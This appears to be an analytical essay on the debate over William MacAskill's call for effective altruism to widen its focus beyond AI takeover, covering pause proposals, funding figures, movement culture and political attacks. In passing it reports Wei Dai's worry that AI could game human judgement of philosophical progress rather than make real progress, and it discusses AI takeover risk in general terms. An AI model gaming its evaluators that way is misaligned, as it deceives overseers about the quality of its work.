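Ord pointed out that someone could still defend working only on AI takeover by also assuming, for instance, that AI will solve our other problems if it doesn't take over. A commenter, RobertM, believes something close to that. He or she thinks superintelligence will almost necessarily take control from humans, for good or ill, but admits in a footnote that this is "asserted without argument". On this view, preserving democracy or shaping AI character would matter mainly as a way of getting a friendly superintelligence.

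RobertM allowed a few exceptions, such as working out whether a proposed goal for superintelligence would let the torture of animals continue, but thought it unlikely that the future would lose between 10% and 90% of its possible value. If a friendly superintelligence would bring about a nearly ideal future, takeover risk accounts for almost all the value that could be lost.

Caleb Parikh, whom MacAskill quotes in the essay, disagreed. Parikh thought extra work on democracy, persuasion and coups would probably do more to get the world through an intelligence explosion than extra work on alignment. Parikh thought the disagreement depended more on how the explosion unfolded than on the odds of catastrophe. If AI's capabilities went from modest to overwhelming before anyone could get useful help from it with coordination, defence or strategy, Parikh would find RobertM's view more compelling.

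MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that Tom Davidson and others at Forethought put the chance of a massive leap once AI automates AI research at 10% or 20%, but their best guess was closer to five years of progress in one year. That would leave months in which AI was powerful enough to help with a coup and governments could still respond. The estimate comes from MacAskill's colleagues, who have been arguing for this kind of work, so an independent one would be useful.

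RobertM also observed that at least a few people already work on many of the listed areas as part of AI safety. RobertM builds tools for better reasoning to make survival more likely, rather than to improve the future if we survive. So people on both sides could support the same work on reasoning tools, and probably on coups and persuasion too, for different reasons. The objection is stronger against work on space governance and the long-term rights of AIs, where most of the benefit would come after superintelligence.

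### What is extra time worth?

Wei Dai's doubts about AI welfare were part of a larger argument that people probably can't reduce all of these problems to an acceptable level without pausing AI development, perhaps for several decades. The economics of AGI may favour concentrated power whatever anyone does. Protecting people from AI persuasion may require metaphilosophy, an account of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell when it is going well. Developing that account could take decades too, judging by related subjects such as the philosophy of mathematics.

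This underlies Wei Dai's worry that a movement founded to solve these problems, as MacAskill proposes, would fill up with people whose incomes and reputations depended on having promising solutions. They would be slow to admit that the problems were too hard for the time available, which would make a pause harder to win. This is a guess about incentives, and so far it doesn't describe MacAskill, who told Wei Dai that he favours slowing the intelligence explosion. It is more plausible as a prediction about an established field with hundreds of jobs at stake.

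MacAskill objected to the idea of an acceptable level and preferred to ask how much good each bit of extra time would do. He thinks the gains diminish at least as fast as on a logarithmic curve, where every doubling of the time is worth the same. On that curve, stretching the explosion from six months to a year would be worth as much as stretching it from one decade to two. The shorter extension is far easier to get, and he thinks it is worth more, because research usually yields its easiest results first, a problem can't be more than fully solved, and even a short delay would keep people from being taken by surprise.

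Wei Dai replied that the original point didn't depend on the shape of the curve, but gave three reasons why long pauses might be worth more than MacAskill supposed. One is that several problems may all have to be solved for the future to go nearly as well as it could. Wei Dai's formula f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) can stand for the chance of solving one problem given x years. That chance rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the first decade and to 0.875 in the second, so the second decade adds less, as MacAskill would expect.

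If there are four such problems, independent of one another, and all must be solved, the chance of success is f to the fourth power. It starts at about 0.06 and rises to 0.32 after ten years and 0.59 after twenty. The first decade adds about 0.25, the second about 0.27, and the third about 0.19, so the gains grow at first and then shrink.

The formula departs from MacAskill's assumption even with a single problem. Going from six months to a year adds less than 0.02, while going from ten years to twenty adds 0.125, nearly eight times as much. With four problems, the longer extension is worth about 28 times as much as the shorter one. Diminishing returns alone don't support MacAskill's conclusion. He also needs the first few months to be especially valuable, and his best reason for thinking they are is surprise, because governments that have had no time to react could do a lot with half a year.

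Wei Dai's other two reasons concern gains that come late. People might find ways to enhance human intelligence, and each new generation would then work faster than the last. Humanity might also reason its way to a good policy on AI, which would make the final stretch before it did so enormously valuable. A six-month delay would be too short for either. Still, a ten-year extension may well be more than 28 times as hard to win as a six-month one. If so, MacAskill would be right about what to campaign for even if Wei Dai's curve is right.

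MacAskill also suggested getting AI to work on these problems sooner, for example by training it to do so. Wei Dai thought this could backfire badly, because humans can rely only on their own judgement to tell whether AI is making philosophical progress, and AI may find it easier to game that judgement than to make progress. In December 2025 another commenter, Will Aldred, asked Wei Dai for a plan B in case there was no pause. Wei Dai suggested asking AI for strategic advice, starting with what questions people should ask it, though they would still have to work out whether to trust the answers.

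### Pause now, or pause later?

In April 2026 Michael Dickens argued in the same thread that if MacAskill favours a pause at human level, making it possible should be a top priority. A pause would require negotiating an agreement, defining red lines and setting up ways to track computer chips. Dickens thought this groundwork was at least as important as the top causes on MacAskill's list.

MacAskill had addressed much of this two months earlier, when Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked him the audience's most popular question: why not campaign for a pause? He said he would "definitely" want to slow down, and perhaps stop, once AI was doing AI research, because that period could be both the fastest and the most dangerous. He added that by then people could use AI's help, governments would be more alert, and researchers could study the generation of AI just before the most dangerous one. He also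 agreed with Wiblin about preparing for a slowdown, and suggested that the United States and China might one day each bring some of their chips to Switzerland and destroy them.

But he thought the campaigns he had seen for pausing now would do harm. If the leading companies stopped training new models, those behind them, including Chinese companies, Meta and xAI, would catch up, and he thinks some of these would be less scrupulous. Everyone could go on stockpiling chips during the pause, so if one developer broke it, progress could be faster than before. He would also like better algorithms sooner, so that AI begins automating research while the world has fewer chips. The intelligence explosion would then be slower and level off earlier.

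These arguments depend on the kind of pause. A ban on surpassing today's best models would let developers who are behind catch up, but a ban on all large training runs would stop them too, if anyone could enforce it. MacAskill thinks it is much easier to count chips than to check what people are doing with them. He saw more promise in limiting the supply of chips, though factories and power stations could still be ready when the limit ended. The faster algorithms he wants would also bring the dangerous period closer and leave less time for the work he wants done first.

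His last argument, about priorities, was that less demanding measures are much more likely to happen than an international pause. For instance, the US government could require each leading company to have a constitution that sets out what its AI is meant to do, and to give the government strong evidence that the AI follows it.

MacAskill himself has proposed a pause of only a month. His *Idea* (2026), a Forum post from the same week as the interview, would have the United States halt frontier development and call an international convention once a panel of experts judged that AI had crossed a defined threshold. He has published little about pausing since, and Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*, which runs to June 2026, lists no later title on it.

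Slowing AI has become a much more respectable idea. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, approaching the kind of delay Wei Dai had in mind. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). By September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made their own commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. The groundwork Dickens wanted is less neglected than it was in April, and MacAskill's view that a pause is too unlikely to be worth much effort should be reconsidered.

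The companies' leaders still don't want to stop. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating a slowdown lasting many years. If the talks failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

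Lifland would pause first and negotiate afterwards, while MacAskill would wait for the threshold. The gap between them narrows as AI takes over more of the research. OpenAI's agents already finish nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, but AI's share of the work is growing steadily, and nothing in that growth marks the point where an intelligence explosion begins. MacAskill would have his panel decide when that point has been reached. He has suggested a panel made up of people such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, perhaps with some sceptics.

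## What would the change do to the effective altruism movement?

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill says the movement would do more good if it spread its people and money more widely across his longer list of causes, but he doesn't say where those people and that money would come from. He ranks the new causes, taken together, at least as high as technical alignment and biorisk, and thinks an additional person generally does more good working on them than on AI safety. He never compares them with malaria nets or campaigns against factory farming.

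The proposal may still affect people who work on global health, because a larger share of the movement for the new causes means a smaller share for the others. If almost nobody works on the new causes today and 30% of the movement eventually does, which is MacAskill's longer-run figure, the movement would have to grow by about 43% for the classic causes to keep everyone they have. At the 20–25% growth that the Centre for Effective Altruism saw in 2025, that would take about two years if every newcomer chose a new cause. Some newcomers will choose other causes, so some existing members would have to switch. People in AI safety are the obvious candidates because they already know the subject.

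### Have the older causes lost anything?

Funding for effective causes has not fallen so far. Moore (2026) estimates in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that organisations inspired by effective altruism moved about $2 billion to such causes in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024. Growth the year before was only about 10%, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)*. Half of the 2025 total came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

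| Share of money moved in 2025 (rough) | Coefficient Giving | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 35% | 70% | 50% |
| Global catastrophic risks, such as AI and pandemics | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Climate change | not listed | 10% | 5% |

The catastrophic-risk share was only about 20% in 2024, so by these figures its funding rose from roughly $240 million to $600 million. Global health funding grew too. Funding for GiveWell, which recommends health charities in poor countries, rose from about $200 million to $490 million, excluding money from Coefficient Giving. In July 2026 GiveWell thanked Coefficient Giving for a new commitment and said it was investigating programmes at a scale it couldn't previously pursue. Moore doesn't list AI character, coups or AI welfare separately, so these figures don't show whether MacAskill's causes gained.

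MacAskill still recommends the older causes to donors. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, when the podcast host Yascha Mounk offered him a minute of publicity, MacAskill suggested GiveWell for global health, and Giving What We Can for people who also want to help animals or reduce the risk of pandemics and nuclear war. He also thinks work on the older causes should change. He sees AI less as a cause than as a set of predictions relevant to nearly every cause, and he would like people in global development to work out how the transition could benefit the poorest.

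His complaint that people in the principles-first camp use the label as cover for the same old causes is harder to substantiate. David Reinstein asked in the comments why it would be a cover and whether there was a prominent example, and MacAskill didn't supply one. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has since launched a fund to spread donations across causes, which may be the closest example. Moore calls it the first of its kind, and the causes he names are global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. But the new causes have few organisations to fund, so this selection could easily reflect caution about immature fields. Zach Robinson's case for the principles-first approach even mentioned digital sentience.

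The Y Combinator comparison doesn't settle much either. An investor that puts 90% of its bets on AI finds out within some years whether they paid off. It also doesn't need to show that it would back other kinds of work, whereas EA's reputation depends partly on doing so. Zach Groff argued that a variety of causes shows newcomers how flexible EA's principles are and how much room they leave for disagreement, and he would worry if more than 50–60% of discussion were about AI. MacAskill's own figure for online debate is about 50%, so the two are close in practice. Groff's worry applies if people treat Y Combinator's 90% as a target.

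### Is EA adrift?

MacAskill finds the EA Forum "pretty underwhelming" and thinks LessWrong, a neighbouring site, is a much better place to post an essay and get good replies. He says people still do plenty of analysis, but in private Slack channels and Google documents. He thinks the Forum stays dull because its dullness keeps good writers away. He considers the slump reversible because LessWrong once declined in the same way and recovered after a relaunch.

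Nick Laing replied that intellectual excitement is only one measure of a movement, and maybe not the most important. Ideas arrive in bursts, and then people need years to carry them out. Laing listed recent successes, including:

- money raised by GiveWell from donors other than Open Philanthropy
- progress against factory farming and lead poisoning
- charities started through an EA incubator that now have multi-million-dollar budgets
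- an 80,000 Hours video about AI with seven million views

He also warned against moving people to the next cause too quickly, because they would give up skills and influence that took years to build. GiveWell's growth in 2025 has since strengthened his case.

MacAskill answered that he hadn't meant to assess the whole movement. He was asking whether EA does the most good, not just a lot of good, and he thinks a movement that gets its priorities wrong gives up a meaningful share of the good it could do. He expects more change in the next two decades than in the last two centuries, so he would be surprised if today's priorities stayed right throughout. He also fears "ossification", where a movement's culture makes its priorities hard to revise. His examples are environmentalists who oppose nuclear power, animal advocates who focus on veganism and workers' movements that oppose capitalism.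 The nuclear example is the best of these. The workers' example is weaker because many socialists would say that opposing capitalism is their movement's purpose.

Some of the quiet on the EA Forum may have more ordinary causes. An academic who comments as "lilly" pointed out that people now publish EA ideas in magazines and journals, where editors check them and more people read them. David Moss blamed a shortage of research comparing one cause with another. People still compare options within a cause, such as methods of slaughter, but that work is narrow and seldom interests people outside the cause. If Moss is right, paying researchers to compare causes would help more than asking busy people to post. Michelle Hutchinson similarly would rather the movement created jobs for this work than harangued people into leaving theirs. She finds the Forum and conferences draining, and sees a lot of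 value in picking one hard goal and pursuing it.

A more worrying kind of drift is that people stop thinking of themselves as effective altruists. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a Forum post, describes a "tidal wave" of effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety, and who build organisations and alliances too large to be tied to a niche ideology. Zabel is more reassuring, saying that most of the intellectual core kept their values and just talk about EA less, but newcomers can't learn those values if nobody mentions them.

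The commenter "cb" suspected motivated reasoning. In his second reason for the change, MacAskill seemed to start from EA being in trouble and ask what would help EA, when he should have asked what would help the world. This criticism seems right, because MacAskill says he doesn't value intellectual progress for its own sake, and if so, the fact that EA is adrift adds little to his case. The new causes would deserve attention even in a thriving movement if they matter, and a lively movement devoted to them would be worse than a dull one if they don't.

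### Are effective altruists the right people?

MacAskill thinks the new causes particularly suit people with an EA mindset, who care about scale, change their minds quickly and are willing to make personal sacrifices, but two people who work on related problems were less sure.

Raymond D, who works on gradual disempowerment, said that effective altruists tend to think in terms of consequences and individuals, and that this shapes which problems they see. MacAskill's list includes persuasion, concentrated human power and the character of AIs. Nearby problems of a different kind include how AI will change the way culture develops, how power might pass from individuals to structures nobody designed, and what counts as one AI when there are many copies. In Raymond D's view, a large group of consequentialists could distort discussion of these problems even if each of them was reasonable. Raymond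 D probably wouldn't press a button that doubled the number of people in all these fields if the newcomers leaned consequentialist.

Wei Dai, who doesn't identify as an effective altruist, objected that EA selects for unusually altruistic people, and took strong confidence in that kind of altruism as a sign of philosophical overconfidence. Such overconfidence does little harm when someone is buying bed nets but could do a lot in a field that depends on good philosophical judgement. Wei Dai exempted MacAskill, who talks openly about his doubts. Wei Dai credited a habit of self-doubt to early work in cryptography, where other people kept finding flaws in ideas that had seemed secure, whereas flaws in a theory of AI rights would take longer to find.

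MacAskill replied that EA shouldn't be the only hub for this work, but that almost nobody else was doing it. He asked whether it had been bad that effective altruists and people close to the movement did nearly all the early work on AI alignment. That was surely better than no work, but it left a young field with one group's assumptions, and it gives today's politicians an easy way to dismiss the whole field as an EA project. The new fields could avoid some of these problems by hiring historians, lawyers and political scientists from outside EA. Another commenter, Mikolaj Kniejski, pointed out that several organisations already work on democracy, though without a focus on AI, which makes MacAskill's reply weaker for that field.

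### Better culture or more people?

MacAskill thinks EA's leaders have concentrated on getting more people and money, and that improving what the movement does with them, which he calls cultivation, is now worth more. He borrows a formula from economics to explain why:

V = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

V is the good that EA does, K is its money, L is its labour, and A is its culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent α measures how much money matters relative to labour. MacAskill puts it below 0.5 for work on the long-term future, where good people are harder to do without.

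To illustrate MacAskill's argument, suppose α is 0.4, money and labour are both 100, and A is 1, so V is 100. A 10% improvement in culture (A) then adds 10 to V. If money and labour both double, V is 200 and the same improvement adds 20, while one more person or dollar adds only what it did before.

It works less well if money grows faster than labour. MacAskill thinks the two are poor substitutes for each other, which calls for a different formula. The standard form is V = A · (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero when substitution is hard. The version he printed multiplies two terms that the standard one adds. The last row of this table uses the standard form with ρ set at −1 for illustration.

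| Change from the starting point | Value of a slightly better culture | Value of one more person | Value of one more dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and labour both double | ×2 | ×1 | ×1 |
| Only money doubles, first formula | ×1.32 | ×1.32 | ×0.66 |
| Only money doubles, hard to substitute | ×1.25 | ×1.56 | ×0.39 |

So a large increase in funding is a good reason to stop worrying about fundraising, but it strengthens the case for recruiting at least as much as the case for cultivation. The year 2025 looked more like the lower rows, since money grew by about 60% on Moore's estimate and engagement with the Centre's programmes grew by less than half that. The formula also leaves out how hard it is to improve a culture. MacAskill thinks some improvements would be easy, though he concedes that cultivation is hard to measure, which makes it hard to know whether anyone has achieved it.

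MacAskill's answer to the shortage of people is that money will increasingly buy AI labour. In Forethought's podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026), he and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed spending charitable money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion, and why wealthy donors should consider handing much of their giving to others. If donors can buy AI labour, knowledge of what to ask it to do becomes the scarce resource, which restores MacAskill's case for cultivation.

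Moore thinks a "third wave" of donors may be coming, many of them rich from AI companies, though he stresses that nobody knows whether or when the money will arrive. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell already account for about 80% of the total. If the new donors delegate their giving to the same few grantmakers, the culture within those organizations will matter far more than the Forum's.

The movement's institutions have mostly kept pursuing growth. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) reported in *CEA is growing again* that the Centre for Effective Altruism planned to speed up its growth and was hiring across several teams. *GWWC's 2026 strategy* reports that Giving What We Can's staff grew from 10 to 16 and that it received about 1,100 new pledges to give away 10% of income. Coefficient Giving roughly tripled its budget for effective giving and careers, to about $30 million. There are smaller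 signs of interest in what MacAskill wanted. On the day his essay appeared, Toby Tremlett, who plans events on the Forum, asked for ideas on getting people to discuss post-AGI governance. Giving What We Can may also start assessing funds that work on democracy and institutions, but that may have nothing to do with MacAskill, and it falls far short of the new curricula he asked for.

### How much does controversy cost?

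MacAskill is harshest about what he calls the "PR mentality". After FTX collapsed, he says, the movement's core began asking what was good for EA's brand instead of which ideas were true and important. He thinks this failed even as publicity, because it mainly caused online discussion to dwindle. He also thinks it is "corrosive to EA's soul", since people who stop trying to find out what's true will end up working on the wrong things. He argues that EA will be controversial whatever it does, so a little more controversy does much less harm than it used to. The left dislikes EA's billionaires, the right disliked its support for SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and much of the tech industry blamed it for the brief firing of OpenAI's Sam Altman.

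David Moss agreed that keeping quiet about an idea, such as concern for animals that may not be sentient, is corrosive because it prevents others from coming to believe it or act on it. But he thought people tend to confuse this with choosing words carefully, which effective altruists do too little. For example, some people who hear "extinction from AI" may think of jobs. Moss wanted effective altruists to test their wording on real audiences, and MacAskill agreed that this was important.

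The Trump administration's criticism of effective altruism in September 2026 tested the claim about downsides. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, called the ideology "dangerous". The same month, Sankar (2026) compared EA's "doomsayers" to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*.

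The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public about AI. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and they write that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. That fits MacAskill's view that a message can survive bad press. But the poll was about AI, not EA, and the article also reports a fear that the attacks could undo the emerging agreement between the parties on AI rules. If that happened, the attacks could do great harm to AI legislation, even if they did little further damage to EA's reputation.

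Some of the criticism also falls on people who never chose to join the dispute over AI, such as animal advocates. While arguing about AI, Sankar cited EA's concern for shrimp as a sign of how strange the philosophy is. MacAskill's new causes would give critics more material of this kind. For example, a hostile official could easily ridicule the idea of votes for AIs.

Abi Olvera, who has been involved in EA since 2017, answered the attacks in October in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026). Olvera argues that critics judge the movement by a loud minority who think AI will probably kill everyone, and that much of EA isn't speaking up. The achievements Olvera lists include the roughly 340,000 lives that GiveWell estimates it has saved, a malaria vaccine trial and campaigns against lead paint. MacAskill would welcome the call for more of EA to speak up. But the defence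 relies almost entirely on causes that EA had before its turn to AI, which is a practical reason to keep them prominent.

Critics on the left worry about money. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warns that its stock market flotation will send billions to the movement. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) charges that the movement increasingly benefits only effective altruists. This is wrong about the movement as a whole, since about half the money goes to global health, but it is fairer to the parts that pay for research, recruitment and community building. Jacobin also points to Manifund, an EA fundraising body, which caused an uproar by hiring Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud over FTX. MacAskill's argument gives no reason to be relaxed about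 controversies like this one, which did not come from saying something true and unpopular.

Williams (2026) made the most serious charge for his proposal in November. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* says that EA has become entangled with the companies building AI and is too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. Part of this applies to MacAskill's list. He wants research on AI welfare and on political rights for AIs, and he leaves open how much power AIs should eventually have. People can study whether an AI can suffer without planning to put it in charge, and someone has to do so before companies settle the question by default. But a movement that takes up these subjects should expect the accusation, so Moss's advice about wording is quite relevant here.

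The charge that the movement is too close to AI companies is harder to rebut. In October 2025, a commenter named Xavier O'Rourke predicted that if people in EA said what they really thought, a growing faction would campaign to slow AI down by populist means, and the newly rich donors from Anthropic wouldn't want to be associated with it. MacAskill's stated reasons for opposing a pause now don't depend on who funds the movement. But outsiders will still find it hard to tell an honest argument against a pause from a convenient one when much of the movement's expected money comes from shares in an AI company. It would help if some of that money went to people who want to stop the company.
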